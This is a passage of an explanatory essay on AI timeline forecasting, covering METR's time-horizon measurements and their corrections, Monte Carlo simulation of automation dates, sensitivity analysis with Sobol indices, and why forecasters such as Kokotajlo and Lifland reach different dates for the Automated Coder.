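Past data do not show whether the trend is superexponential either. METR found a doubling time of 3.5 months for 2024 and early 2025, compared with seven months since 2019. Lifland and Jurkovic initially cited this speedup as evidence for superexponential growth, but the AI Futures Project no longer considers it strong evidence. Kokotajlo points out that other benchmarks sped up too, including ones that nobody expects to grow superexponentially. He thinks progress more likely sped up because companies began spending much more on reinforcement learning, which trains an AI by rewarding successful attempts. Once reinforcement learning takes up most of the training budget, spending on it cannot keep growing as fast, so he expects progress to slow towards its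 earlier pace.

### How long a horizon full automation needs

The disagreement between ten years and a month and a half comes mostly from different views of METR's tasks. Lifland first estimates that an AI able to do six-month projects at a real company could automate the company's coding. The requirement on METR's scale is higher because METR's tasks give clearer feedback than real work. The people METR times are also less skilled than the best programmers and start without knowing the code. In one comparison, they took 5 to 18 times as long to fix problems in METR's own software as people who knew it. If they take ten days over a job that an insider would finish in one, an AI that does the job is credited with a ten-day task instead of a one-day task.

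Jurkovic points out that the people in METR's tests have a time horizon of only about 90 minutes on the same scale. An AI with a similar score might already outperform people at many coding tasks, and one with a horizon of a month could automate much of AI research with a little help from colleagues. Jurkovic treats ten years as a sensible upper bound, whereas Lifland's 80% interval extends to 1,200 years.

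Kokotajlo is similarly unsure whether a time horizon of a month is enough for full automation or whether it needs a century. Starting from a 16-hour horizon that doubles in four months, the trend reaches the century requirement 41 months after the month requirement if the doubling time stays constant, but only 18 months after it if each doubling takes 10% less time than the last. A test of the requirement should therefore use both shapes, because testing only with shrinking doubling times would understate how much the requirement matters.

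### METR's tests of its own measurements

All of these calculations start from METR's measured horizons, which depend on METR's modelling choices. In March 2026, METR corrected a mistake in how it fitted the curves that relate an AI's chance of success to task length. The method had included a penalty that made the curves too shallow. Removing the penalty lowered the 50% horizons of recent AI models by up to 20% and affected earlier models less.

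METR then tried other reasonable choices, and the table shows how they change the results for recent models. METR's estimates for errors in task length are especially uncertain, and the brackets give the ranges it cannot rule out.

| Change | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the penalty | Up to 20% lower | Generally higher |
| Use a different success curve | Up to 35% lower | Up to 100% higher |
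| Leave out public tasks | Mostly similar, but 40% lower for Claude Opus 4.6 | Mostly lower |
| Allow for errors in task length | About 30% lower (0 to 60%) | About 20% higher (0 to 50%) |

The success curve matters because AI sometimes fails at very easy tasks. METR's standard curve gives such failures almost no probability, so a few of them make the whole curve shallower, which raises the 50% horizon and lowers the 80% horizon. To measure this effect, METR changed the results for Claude Opus 4.6 so that it succeeded at every task shorter than 15 minutes. Although the altered results were strictly better, the 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while the 80% horizon nearly doubled to more than two hours.

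The fall for Opus 4.6 when public tasks are excluded comes almost entirely from a handful of research-engineering problems. On four of them, its success rate was 86% to 100%, compared with 0% to 50% for its predecessor. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks, and METR suspects the result mainly shows how much a few tasks can matter.

Task lengths are uncertain as well. METR estimates that 80% of individual people's times fall within about a factor of three of a task's true length. When a researcher guesses the length instead, the factor is four. Because of these errors, METR has probably overestimated the length of many of the tasks it lists as longest, which inflates the scores of the AI models that can do them.

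Allowing for these errors and leaving out the public tasks lowers the 50% horizon of Opus 4.6 from 12 hours to 5 hours 20 minutes, though METR warns against relying on the exact figure. This reduction is equivalent to slightly more than one doubling. If it changes only the starting point of a trend that doubles steadily every four months, it delays that trend by less than five months.

The larger risk is an error in the slope. Suppose an older AI model had a horizon of 1.5 hours a year before Opus 4.6. If Opus 4.6's horizon is 12 hours, the horizon doubled three times that year, or once every four months, and the trend reaches 2,000 hours in another 30 months. If the correction lowers only the newer result, to 5 hours 20 minutes, the doubling time is about six and a half months, and reaching 2,000 hours takes 56 months. The example is simplified, but METR did find that errors in task length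 had little effect on 50% horizons before Claude Opus 4.5.

Corrections that affect the newest models most also change the apparent shape of the trend. If METR's method overstates only the latest 50% horizons, a steady trend will look as if it is accelerating. But most of the corrections raise 80% horizons, which the *AI 2027* model and the AI Futures Model use. A reduction in the 50% horizon in METR's tests is therefore not a reason to lower the 80% horizon.

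The choice of dates can affect the estimated doubling time as much as the measurement does. The AI Futures Project compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 80% horizon of 15 minutes with the 26 minutes of GPT-5, which OpenAI released on 7 August 2025. Counting from Claude's release in February, the doubling time is seven months. The project also counts from 1 April, when it says it published its forecast, and gets about four months. That calculation uses an interval of 3.2 months, but 1 April to 7 August is 4.2 months, which gives a doubling time of 5.3 months.

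Better statistics cannot make up for the lack of long tasks. METR warned in May 2026 that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. In the first table, the trends with steady and shrinking doubling times do not differ by a factor of two until horizons reach hundreds of hours. Kokotajlo feared in December 2025 that METR would largely give up measuring horizons by 2027, because long tasks cost so much to create and to test on people. If it did, nobody could tell whether horizons were still growing steadily or heading for infinity. This is one reason to also use anchors such as uplift or revenue.

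## Turning parameter ranges into a probability distribution

Changing assumptions one at a time produces a list of dates but not their probabilities. A Monte Carlo simulation estimates those probabilities. The user chooses a distribution for every parameter, and a computer draws one value from each, runs the model and records the date. After thousands of runs, the share that reached the milestone by a given year is the model's probability of reaching it by then.

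### Drawing values and counting dates

The three-parameter uplift model is small enough to show each step. Suppose a user thinks there is a 10% chance that the gain from AI doubles in less than 3.5 months and a 10% chance that it takes more than 7 months. These two values are the 10th and 90th percentiles. They don't determine how the probability is spread between and beyond them, so the user also has to choose the shape of the distribution.

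A lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of the value follows a bell curve, suits quantities that are never negative and that people judge by ratios. On a bell curve, the 10th and 90th percentiles lie 1.28 standard deviations below and above the middle. The logarithm's mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ are therefore

$$\mu = \frac{\ln p_{10} + \ln p_{90}}{2} \qquad\qquad \sigma = \frac{\ln p_{90} - \ln p_{10}}{2.563}$$

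For the doubling time, the median $e^{\mu}$ is $\sqrt{3.5 \times 7}$, or 4.95 months, and $\sigma$ is $\ln 2 / 2.563$, or 0.27. The table shows the same calculations for the other two parameters. The ranges are invented, but their medians are close to Kokotajlo's values.

| Parameter | 10th percentile | 90th percentile | Median | $\sigma$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doubling time, in months | 3.5 | 7 | 4.95 | 0.27 |
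| Gain today (uplift minus 1) | 0.33 | 3 | 1 | 0.86 |
| Gain at the Automated Coder | 9 | 40 | 19 | 0.58 |

The distributions describe the gain because a lognormal distribution for uplift itself would include values below 1, for which the formula has no answer. A lognormal gain is always above zero, so a user who seriously doubts that AI helps programmers at all has to assign a separate probability to its not helping.

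For each run, the computer draws a number $z$ for every parameter from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, then sets that parameter to its median times $e^{\sigma z}$. For example, draws of 0.5, −1 and 1 give a doubling time of 5.7 months, a gain today of 0.42 and a required gain of 34. With these values, the formula comes to 36 months, so the run's result is August 2029.

Across many such runs, 10% reach the Automated Coder within 10 months of August 2026 (by June 2027), half within 21 months (by spring 2028) and 90% within 35 months (by July 2029).

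In about one run in 450, the value drawn for today's gain is above the required gain. This would mean that the Automated Coder already exists, so the user should discard the run and draw again.

The random error in a probability $p$ estimated from $n$ runs is about $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$. Near 50%, that is about five percentage points with 100 runs and half a point with 10,000. Adding runs reduces only this random error, not the error from a badly chosen range.

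### Parameters that depend on each other

The runs above draw each parameter independently, but a user's beliefs about them may be linked. For example, the more someone trusts the surveys of Anthropic's staff, the higher they will probably think uplift is and the faster they will probably think it is doubling. To give two parameters a correlation of $\rho$, the computer draws two independent numbers, $z_1$ and $e$, then uses $z_1$ for the first parameter and $z_2 = \rho z_1 + \sqrt{1-\rho^2}\,e$ for the second.

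| How the user draws the values | 10% of runs arrive within | 50% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three independently | 10 months | 21 months | 35 months |
| A high gain today tends to come with a short doubling time ($\rho = -0.6$) | 9 months | 21 months | 39 months |
| A high gain today tends to come with a high requirement ($\rho = 0.6$) | 13 months | 21 months | 32 months |

In the second row, the two parameters tend to move the date in the same direction, so more runs end up very early or very late. In the third row, their effects partly cancel. For example, a broad definition of uplift raises both today's figure and the figure that full automation requires. Drawing the correlated parameters independently barely changes the median here, but it makes the range too narrow in the second row and too wide in the third.

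Correlations between parameters also affect how results relate to one another. The AI Futures Project specified that coding skill and research taste tend to improve quickly in the same runs. In 17% of its December 2025 simulations, improvements in taste alone would shorten successive doublings at least as sharply as in the *AI 2027* model. Among simulations that reached the superhuman coder in 2027, the share was 35%. Some of this difference would remain even if the parameters were drawn independently, because several of them affect progress both before and after full automation.

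Kokotajlo doubts that early arrival and fast takeoff go together. If the Automated Coder arrives late, companies will have accumulated vast amounts of compute by then, which might make the takeoff extremely fast. A user who agrees would need to weaken or reverse the link.

### The Full Takeoff Model's 10,000 runs

*What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (Davidson, 2023) reports older but more fully documented simulations. For each parameter, half the draws fall between the conservative value and the best guess, and half between the best guess and the aggressive value. Within each half, the distribution is uniform on a logarithmic scale. For example, if the FLOP gap had a best guess of 10,000-fold and outer values of 10-fold and 100 million-fold, a sixth of the draws would fall between 10-fold and 100-fold, and an eighth between 10 million-fold and 100 million-fold.

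No draw can fall outside the outer values. However, the instructions for the published code describe these values as the 5th and 95th percentiles, which would allow more extreme draws, so a user should check which rule applies before comparing tails.

The simulations include three main correlations. Spending tends to grow quickly in all areas of AI or in none. A high training requirement for AGI tends to come with a wide FLOP gap, and a low requirement tends to come with fast growth in investment. Davidson thinks he made the correlations too strong, which would exaggerate the tails, while the limits on each parameter shrink them.

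The training requirement has its own distribution, which Davidson adapted from Bio Anchors. He raised the requirement tenfold because AGI is a more demanding milestone than transformative AI. He also cut the probability that training takes more computation than evolution did, from 10% to 4%. The median is about $10^{36}$ operations with 2020 algorithms. When a run implies that AI could already automate too much of the economy, the program redraws the other parameters but keeps the training requirement. Bio Anchors had already lowered the probability of small requirements for the same reason, so redrawing this parameter too would count the same evidence twice.

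An "aggressive" version lowers the median requirement to about $10^{31}$ operations. Epoch AI, which ran the simulations, says this is the only difference between the two versions.

| Share of runs with full automation | Standard version | Aggressive version |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2025.7 | 2024.8 |
| 10% | 2029.6 | 2027.0 |
| 20% | 2032.7 | 2028.6 |
| 50% | 2043.3 | 2033.7 |
| 80% | 2070.3 | 2044.1 |
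| 90% | 2100 or later | 2054.9 |
| 99% | 2100 or later | 2100 or later |

The input data are too old for these dates to serve as current forecasts, but the table is useful for learning to read such results. Lowering the requirement brings the 10% date forward by less than three years, the median by almost ten and the 80% date by 26. Much of the difference is in the late runs, which a comparison of medians alone would miss.

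### Reading the results

The median, the date by which half the runs have arrived, may not be the most likely date. In the standard version, about 3.2% of runs arrive each year between the 10% and 20% dates, 2.8% a year from then to the median, and 1.1% a year from the median to the 80% date. So the most likely year is probably in the early 2030s, about ten years before the median. In the uplift example, the most likely wait is 18 months, the median just under 21 and the mean 22.

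The gap is wider in the Full Takeoff Model because of its long right tail. In the standard version, no run can arrive more than about 20 years before the median, because that would be earlier than the model's publication in 2023, but runs can arrive any number of years after it. The late runs are also the least trustworthy. The AI Futures Project suggests that a trend will continue for about as long as it has lasted so far, and acknowledges that its own model is more likely to diverge dramatically from reality the further ahead it simulates.

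In the standard version, 89% of runs reach full automation before 2100. The results do not show whether the other 11% would reach it in 2101 or never, but these runs still have to count in the total. The published mean of 2051.5 seems to treat them as reaching it in 2100, so the mean depends on when the simulation stops. The median does not, as long as more than half the runs reach full automation before then.

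Some tables leave out the runs that fail to arrive. Doing that here would make the median roughly 2041, the date by which 44.5% of all runs had arrived. The 90th percentile would drop from beyond 2100 to about 2070, the date by which 80.1% had arrived. A user comparing two models should therefore check whether each model's percentiles are conditional on arrival.

Davidson's median takeoff of 2.9 years is conditional in this way, because it covers only runs that reach full automation by 2100. Subtracting it from the median date for full automation gives 2040.4 for 20% automation, but the simulations' median for that milestone is 2038.3. Each median comes from a different run, so the difference between two medians is generally not the median difference.

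### Why the middle run can miss the median

Many users run a model once with every parameter at its median and treat the result as the median forecast. This works if only one parameter is uncertain and raising it always moves the date in the same direction. With several uncertain parameters, the result may differ from the median forecast, though in the uplift example the error is only about half a month.

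Some uncertainties have no middle value. In the *AI 2027* model, for example, each run must use doubling times that either stay constant or shrink, and Lifland considered the two options equally likely. With his other values at their medians, the two options give dates 20 months apart, and a simulation that mixes them could have a median different from both.

The Full Takeoff Model's simulations produce a takeoff about two years shorter than its best-guess run does. Davidson attributes about one of those years to redrawing implausible values. Most of the other year comes from allowing for the possibility that AI research is easier to automate than the rest of the economy, an uncertainty that can only shorten the takeoff.

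The difference between single runs and simulations also helps explain why people quote both 2040 and 2045 for this model. Davidson's best-guess run gives 2044, or about 2039 if a trained AI can make up for less training by thinking longer. The 2040 that the AI Futures Project quotes is therefore probably from a best-guess run that includes this effect. The 2045 date comes from simulations, according to the *Description of the Full Takeoff Model*.

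That accounts for only part of the five years, because the simulations in the table have a median of 2043.3. The remaining difference of almost two years is between two sets of simulations. The description gives a median takeoff of 3.6 years instead of 2.9, so it may refer to an earlier version. Leaving out runs that never arrive would make the median earlier, so it cannot explain the later date.

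The simulations have a faster takeoff than the best-guess run but reach AGI later. The redrawing could explain both differences, because it narrows the FLOP gap, which shortens the takeoff but delays AGI.

### From the model's output to a forecast

A simulation covers only the uncertainty its user puts into it. Forecasters therefore adjust the output for what the model leaves out to get their all-things-considered forecast.

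The AI Futures Project's model produced a median of late 2030 for the Automated Coder and a 90th percentile of 2062. In December 2025, Lifland moved the median to mid-2032 and the 90th percentile to 2085. His 10th percentile was 2027.5. His main reason was that the model might contain unknown mistakes. He also thought a shortage of training data could slow progress, especially if AI-generated data proved an inadequate substitute, whereas the model assumes that data improve in proportion to algorithms.

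Lifland had made a similar adjustment to the *AI 2027* model, choosing 2030 for the superhuman coder when the model's output was December 2028. He later thought 2030 looked closer to the truth, and this encouraged him to adjust the new model's output too, though by less because the new model was better tested. This is weak support for the new adjustment, because neither date had arrived when he wrote and he was judging his earlier forecast by his newer beliefs.

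Adjustments can make forecasts earlier or wider, as well as later. Lifland raised the probability that superintelligence arrives less than three years after the Automated Coder from 43% to 60%, mainly because the model leaves out AI speeding up chip research and production. In December 2025, Kokotajlo kept the median date for the Automated Coder but widened the distribution in both directions. He gave a 9% chance of "things going crazy" by the end of 2026 and a 6% chance that there would still be no AGI in 2050.

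Davidson also widened his distribution. His median takeoff stayed at about three years, but the 10th percentile fell from 0.8 to 0.3 years and the 90th rose from 12.5 to 20. The model leaves out sudden jumps in AI capabilities, which could shorten the takeoff, and delays in collecting data, deploying AI and moving staff to other tasks, which could lengthen it.

In August 2026, the AI Futures Project's model with Halstead's parameters gave a 70% chance of the Automated Coder by January 2030 and nearly 90% by January 2035. Halstead thought this was too confident and lowered the figures to 60% and 80%. He expected unknown factors to delay the median. He also worried that AI's poor judgment about what is true, or its failure to do what people intend, could hold back coding even as its technical skill improved. But early results on research taste and higher expected spending pointed to earlier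 dates. He did not say how much each consideration changed his estimates.

Both the original and the adjusted figures leave about 20% for the five years between the start of 2030 and January 2035. Halstead in effect moved ten percentage points from before 2030 to after January 2035, which doubled the probability of arrival after that later date.

Halstead carried such a change through to later milestones by reweighting the simulations. With his rounded figures, each run that reaches the Automated Coder before 2030 would get a weight of 0.86 (60 divided by 70), each run that reaches it from 2030 to 2035 a weight of 1, and each run that reaches it later a weight of 2. The dates of later milestones in each run get the same weight, so the forecasts stay consistent.

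He adjusted the length of the takeoff within individual runs by limiting the time from the Automated Coder to TED-AI. Each run was equally likely to have a maximum of two, five or ten years, or no maximum, to account for AI speeding up hardware research. Each run also had a 25% chance of a minimum of six months, in case research includes sequential steps that the model leaves out. The limits change the extreme runs most and leave many others unchanged.

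### Adding deliberate slowdowns

Since August 2026, the AI Futures Project's forecasts have applied only if progress goes as fast as is technically feasible. Its members considered this more informative than also guessing how likely slowdowns of various sizes are. Davidson's forecasts include ordinary testing and gradual deployment but leave out unusually large efforts to slow down, such as delaying deployment by more than six months because of catastrophic risks.

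A reader who expects governments or companies to slow AI down therefore has to add this separately. As an invented example, suppose there is a 30% chance of a slowdown that delays the Automated Coder by five years whenever it would otherwise have arrived. With Halstead's adjusted figures, the probability of arrival by January 2035 is

$$0.7 \times 80\% + 0.3 \times 60\% = 74\%$$

Without the delay, the Automated Coder has a 60% chance of arriving by January 2030. Including the delay in the model lowers this to 42%, because the Automated Coder cannot arrive by then in any slowed run.

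A fixed delay is crude because a slowdown that begins in 2029 cannot affect an AI that arrives in 2028. A simulation can draw a starting month $s$ and a speed $r$, the fraction of normal progress that continues. A run that would have arrived in month $t$, after the slowdown begins, then arrives in month

$$s + \frac{t-s}{r}$$

If the speed of progress halves after 12 months, an arrival due in month 21 moves to month 30. If the slowdown lasts $L$ months and progress runs at a fraction $r$ of its normal speed during that time, the delay is at most $L(1-r)$ months. Two years at half speed therefore delay arrival by at most one year.

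The chance of a slowdown may also depend on how fast AI is improving. If governments act only when progress alarms them, slowdowns will mostly affect runs with early arrival dates. Drawing slowdowns independently of progress would miss this. Users also need to check their input series. If they have already lowered compute growth in anticipation of new laws, adding a slowdown would count those laws twice.

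### Does a simulation make guesses look precise?

Critics of the *AI 2027* model object that a simulation makes guesses look more precise than they are. Readers cannot reproduce the intuition behind a parameter, and pages of numbers may persuade people who would have questioned the guess on its own. The objection applies to every simulation in this section, since each uses some inputs that nobody has measured.

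Widening a parameter's range does not fully account for uncertainty about its median. Suppose a forecaster has no reason to prefer a median doubling time of 4 months over one of 6 months. A simulation requires one median, and a wide distribution around 5 months still commits the forecaster to a median of 5. Some critics therefore argue for keeping every median that seems equally defensible and reporting the resulting range of probabilities.

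The choice of median makes a large difference in the uplift example with independent draws. The chance of the Automated Coder by the end of 2028 is 77% with the original median of 4.95 months, 90% with a median of 4 months and 60% with a median of 6 months. The random error with 10,000 runs is only 0.4 percentage points, but that precision doesn't help the forecaster choose between these figures.

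The modelers agree that they cannot determine the parameters precisely, but argue that any forecast covering all the important factors needs some intuitive estimates, and that forecasting without a model would only hide them. Intelligence analysts and successful participants in forecasting tournaments also rely on such estimates. The AI Futures Project's best guess is that extrapolating trends with numbers has a better track record than intuition alone.

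The comparison with forecasting tournaments is weaker than it sounds, because tournament participants learn from many questions whose answers become known, and nobody has had that feedback on full automation. The modelers' reply is a good reason to publish a model with its guesses visible, but it does not justify reporting 77% when the forecaster has no reason to prefer the median that produced it. A forecaster undecided between medians of 4 and 6 months can run the simulation with both and report a probability of 60% to 90%.

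## Finding which parameters account for the spread

A simulation shows how widely a forecast's results spread, but not which parameters account for the spread. Global sensitivity analysis varies all the parameters together and divides the spread of the results among them. *BSM Sensitivity Analysis and Meta-Modeling Next Steps* (Inman and Hettinger, 2023), a briefing from a US energy laboratory, describes using it to find the parameter whose true value, once known, would reduce the spread most. A forecaster could look for better evidence about that parameter first.

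### Dividing the variance

The usual measure of spread is the variance, the square of the standard deviation. When parameters are independent, the variance divides into parts that add up to the whole.

In the uplift model, the time to the Automated Coder is $T = D \times L$, where $D$ is the doubling time and $L$ now stands for the number of doublings remaining. Suppose $D$ has a mean of 5 months and a standard deviation of 1.5, and $L$ has a mean of 4.25 and a standard deviation of 1. If the two are independent, the variance of their product is

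$$\operatorname{Var}(T) = \mu_L^2\sigma_D^2 + \mu_D^2\sigma_L^2 + \sigma_D^2\sigma_L^2 = 40.6 + 25 + 2.25 \approx 67.9$$

where $\mu$ is a mean and $\sigma$ a standard deviation. The doubling time alone accounts for 60% of the variance and the number of doublings for 37%. The remaining 3% is an interaction, because an extra doubling costs more time when each doubling is long.

Statisticians call such fractions Sobol indices. A parameter's first-order share is the fraction of the variance that would disappear, on average, if someone learned its true value:

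$$S_i = \frac{\operatorname{Var}\big(E[T \mid X_i]\big)}{\operatorname{Var}(T)}$$

Here $X_i$ is the parameter and $E[T \mid X_i]$ is the average result at a given value of it. The total share also counts every interaction that involves the parameter. It is the fraction of the variance that would remain, on average, if someone knew all the other parameters, written $X_{\sim i}$:

$$S_i^{\text{total}} = \frac{E\big[\operatorname{Var}(T \mid X_{\sim i})\big]}{\operatorname{Var}(T)}$$

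The total shares are 63% for $D$ and 40% for $L$, which add up to 103% because both include the interaction. The total share is the better guide for simplifying a model, since a parameter with a small first-order share may still matter in combination with others.

The next table shows what better evidence would achieve.

| Uncertainty | Variance of $T$ | Standard deviation of $T$ |
|---|---|---|
| As stated | 67.9 | 8.2 months |
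| Half as much in $L$ | 47.5 | 6.9 months |
| Half as much in $D$ | 35.7 | 6.0 months |

Halving the uncertainty in the doubling time $D$ narrows the forecast by 27%, compared with 16% for the number of doublings $L$. In a product, the parameter with the larger uncertainty relative to its mean contributes more to the spread. This relative uncertainty is 30% for $D$ and 24% for $L$.

These reductions are averages, so a particular discovery can still widen the forecast. If the doubling time turned out to be 9 months, the uncertainty in $L$ alone would give a standard deviation of 9 months, more than before. A reader asked the AI Futures Project whether a year of new data should make the date of the Automated Coder less uncertain. One author expected it to, but thought that evidence for a later date could make it more uncertain, partly because compute and staff grow more slowly in later years.

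The ranking also depends on the ranges. With the wider ranges from the simulated uplift example, today's gain accounts for about 41% of the variance, the doubling time for 36% and the threshold for 19%, and interactions account for the rest. Today's gain and the threshold together determine $L$, so $L$ now accounts for more of the variance than $D$.

When parameters are correlated, their first-order shares no longer describe separate parts of the variance. If $D$ and $L$ followed bell curves with a correlation of 0.5, the shares would be 80% and 68%, because learning the value of one parameter would also reveal something about the other. This matters for the AI Futures Model, which correlates some parameters by design.

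### Getting the shares from simulations

Few timeline models have a formula for the variance, so users have to estimate each parameter's share of it from runs. They can estimate a first-order share without new runs by grouping existing runs that have similar values of the parameter, averaging the dates in each group, and dividing the variance of those averages by the variance of all the dates.

Estimating total shares takes more runs. A standard method draws two independent sets of $N$ runs, then repeats the first set once for each parameter, taking only that parameter's values from the second set. With $k$ parameters, this takes $N(k+2)$ runs. If $N$ is 1,000, that is 7,000 runs for the five parameters with ranges in Kwa's model and 35,000 for the AI Futures Model's 33 parameters. According to an author's comment on *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), a run on the project's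 website took about a second, so 35,000 would take almost ten hours.

A small grid gives a rough answer much sooner. The nine approximate dates for Kwa's model, one for each combination of three values of $\beta$ and three of $1/v$, are enough. If all nine combinations are equally likely, slowness of automation ($1/v$) accounts for about two-thirds of the variance, diminishing returns ($\beta$) for a quarter, and their interaction for about 8%. The shares in Kwa's simulations differ because his triangular distributions make the extreme values much less likely.

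METR's sensitivity chart for the model is a global test because it samples the other parameters. Its curves resemble the averages in the first-order formula, but with medians instead of means. The chart does not divide the variance among the parameters, and it can hide interactions. For example, in Kwa's fast runs labour grows faster than compute, so giving labour more weight speeds up progress. In runs that reach 99% automation around 2034, the two grow at about the same rate, and the weight matters less. A median curve over both kinds of run shows only the typical effect.

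Rank correlation is a test that needs even less computation. The user replaces each parameter value and each date with its position in the sorted list, then calculates the correlation between the positions. A value near 1 or −1 means the parameter largely determines the order of the dates. In the $D \times L$ example, the ordinary correlations with $T$ are 0.77 and 0.61, and the rank correlations are close to these. Squaring the ordinary correlations recovers the 60% and 37%.

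Ranking the results also works for runs that never reach the milestone, because they can be placed last. Including those runs in the variance makes it depend on the date at which the simulation stops. However, rank correlation misses a parameter that delays the milestone at both ends of its range. PAWN, a method covered in a report by the UK's National Physical Laboratory (NPL, 2024), avoids both problems by comparing the whole distribution of results with the distribution when one parameter is fixed.

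### How little a one-at-a-time test covers

*How to Avoid a Perfunctory Sensitivity Analysis* (Saltelli and Annoni, 2010) uses geometry to show how many of the possible combinations of parameter values a one-at-a-time test leaves out.

Suppose every parameter runs from −1 to 1. The possible combinations of two parameters fill a square, those of three fill a cube, and those of $k$ fill a $k$-dimensional cube. Every run in a one-at-a-time test differs from the centre in only one direction, so all the runs lie within the ball that just touches the cube's faces. The ball fills this fraction of the cube:

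$$\frac{\pi^{k/2}}{2^k\,\Gamma(k/2+1)}$$

$\Gamma$ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions. The ball fills 79% of the space for two parameters, 52% for three and 0.25% for ten. Saltelli (2016) therefore says that a test of ten parameters leaves 99.75% of the possible combinations unexplored, and compares this to "total blindness". For 33 parameters, the ball fills about two parts in $10^{16}$.

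That comparison is too strong for many timeline models. The fraction measures how much of the parameter space the test covers, not how much the results change in the rest of it. In the $D \times L$ example, the interaction that the test misses accounts for only 3% of the variance. The missing combinations matter more for extreme dates. In Kwa's grid, the latest date, early 2042, occurs only when both parameters are unfavourable. Changing either one alone gives early 2038 at the latest. Saltelli recommends spreading the runs as evenly as possible over all the combinations.

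### The AI Futures Model's ranking

The website's five main sliders correspond to the most influential parameters in a sensitivity analysis on the same site. The AI Futures Project published the analysis, which one of its authors describes as basic. Kwa's summary, in comments on *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model*, ranks the doubling difficulty growth factor as the most influential parameter for the date of the Automated Coder, ahead of the present doubling time and the required horizon.

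The improvement rate of research taste matters most, but several other parameters can also stretch the time from the Automated Coder to superintelligence beyond six and a half years. They include the growth rate of software efficiency in 2024, the slowdown from cutting experiment compute to a tenth, the research taste of an Automated Coder, and the speed of research with unlimited coding labour. Kwa says the last is on the list mostly because its range is wide, with a 90% interval from 2 to 201 times the normal speed.

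The reported results show how far a date or duration can move when one parameter changes and the others stay fixed. For example, varying the doubling difficulty growth factor moves the date between 2028 and 2049. These results don't measure each parameter's share of the variance. A parameter that moves the date by 21 years between two unlikely extremes could account for less of the spread than one that moves it by ten years between likely values.

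The three time-horizon parameters also overlap, because in the model they only serve to set the effective compute that the Automated Coder requires. An exchange in the same comments shows the effect. A commenter noticed that changing the growth factor from 0.90 to 1 lengthened the time from the Automated Coder to superintelligence from 2.7 years to more than four, although the parameter should affect only the period before the Automated Coder. One author suspected that compute grew more slowly during the takeoff when it started later, and tested this by delaying the start in different ways.

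| Change to the settings | Automated Coder | Superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| Growth factor of 0.99 | January 2040 | March 2044 |
| Present doubling time of 9.5 months | December 2039 | February 2044 |
| Maximum required horizon, growth factor of 0.95 | July 2038 | August 2042 |

The first two rows have the same takeoff length, and the third row's is only slightly shorter. A user could therefore treat the time-horizon parameters as one group and calculate a single share for the effective compute requirement. The author also found that raising the required horizon to its maximum could not delay the Automated Coder until 2040 unless another parameter changed too. Testing one parameter at a time makes the required horizon look less important than it would be with a slower trend.

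### Filtering the runs by outcome

To see what an outcome depends on, a user can select the runs that produce it and compare their inputs with those of all the runs. In the $D \times L$ example with bell curves, the earliest tenth of runs arrive within about 11 months. Their doubling time averages 2.9 months instead of 5, which is 1.4 standard deviations below the mean, and they need an average of 3.3 doublings instead of 4.25, which is 1.0 below. In the latest tenth, doubling time is 1.3 standard deviations above its mean and the number of doublings is 1.1 above. A short doubling time is therefore more characteristic of early runs than a long one is of late runs.

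The AI Futures Project used this method to study whether early automation and fast takeoff go together. Its measure of feedback, $b$, is the length of each doubling of AI's effect on research speed relative to the one before, when only research taste improves after full automation:

$$b = 2^{\beta/m - 1}$$

$\beta$ measures how quickly software improvements get harder to find, and $m$ is the number of doublings of research taste per doubling of effective compute. Lifland's median values are about 0.315 for $\beta$ and 0.248 for $m$, so each doubling takes 1.2 times as long as the last. For this factor to be about 0.7, as in the *AI 2027* model, $m$ has to be roughly twice $\beta$.

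Feedback is at least this strong in 17% of all runs, but in 35% of those that reach a superhuman coder in 2027. If both percentages use the same cutoff, we can reverse the comparison with Bayes' rule. Runs with strong feedback are about 2.6 times as likely as the others to reach a superhuman coder in 2027:

$$\frac{0.35/0.17}{0.65/0.83} \approx 2.6$$

Part of this link comes from parameters that matter both before and after the superhuman coder. $\beta$ is a likely example, because a low value reduces the drag on software progress throughout. Another part comes from the correlation that the AI Futures Project assumed between coding and research taste, so the 35% is not independent evidence that early automation and strong feedback go together. Rerunning the simulation without that correlation would show how much of the difference comes from the shared parameters.

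Early runs have faster compute growth, which shortens their takeoffs, but the faster growth cannot explain the result because $b$ excludes compute growth. An early date also does not require strong feedback, since 65% of the selected runs have weaker feedback than the *AI 2027* model.

Filtering leaves fewer runs to study. If 5% of 1,000 runs have the chosen outcome, only 50 remain, and a share of 35% among them has a standard error of about seven percentage points.

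### Why Kokotajlo and Lifland get different dates

Replacing one forecaster's parameter values with a second forecaster's, one after another, can explain the gap between their dates. Lifland did this in a reply to a reader of the AI Futures Project's blog, using both forecasters' settings from April 2026.

| Settings | Automated Coder | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo's median values | June 2028 | |
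| Present doubling time of 4.5 months instead of 4 | October 2028 | 4 months later |
| Required 80% horizon of 125 years instead of 1 | December 2029 | 14 months later |
| All of Lifland's median values | November 2029 | 1 month earlier |

Each row of the table keeps the changes from the rows above it. Two parameters explain all of the 17-month gap, and most of it comes from the required horizon. The remaining differences either have little effect or offset one another. The growth factor does not appear here, although it has the largest effect in the published ranking. A parameter can make each person's forecast uncertain even if they agree on its value.

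The order of the replacements can affect the result. Suppose one forecaster expects 4 doublings of 4 months each, and another expects 6 doublings of 5 months each. Their dates are 14 months apart. Changing the doubling time first attributes 4 months of the gap to it, while changing it second attributes 6. Averaging the results from both orders is fairer. Lifland reports only one order, so the split between 4 and 14 months is approximate.

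Lifland also explains the beliefs behind the numbers. Kokotajlo gives slightly less weight to progress returning part of the way to its older, slower trend. He also thinks an Automated Coder can be less reliable and the tasks it has to automate are shorter. Part of the disagreement about task length is about how to count time when many people work on a task in parallel.

Kokotajlo also argues that an AI may need to handle only tasks long enough for it to start improving quickly, after which its time horizon would always stay ahead of the tasks it needs to do. Lifland says he does not fully understand this argument. The disagreement is partly about how the model should work, even though it enters the model as a different required horizon.

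The forecasters' all-things-considered views also differ for reasons outside the model. Lifland guesses that the biggest reason is "pure vibes". When Kokotajlo extrapolates the progress of coding agents, his intuition is that the Automated Coder will arrive in 2027 or perhaps 2028, while Lifland's is that it will take longer. Changing the model's settings can't measure this difference in intuition.

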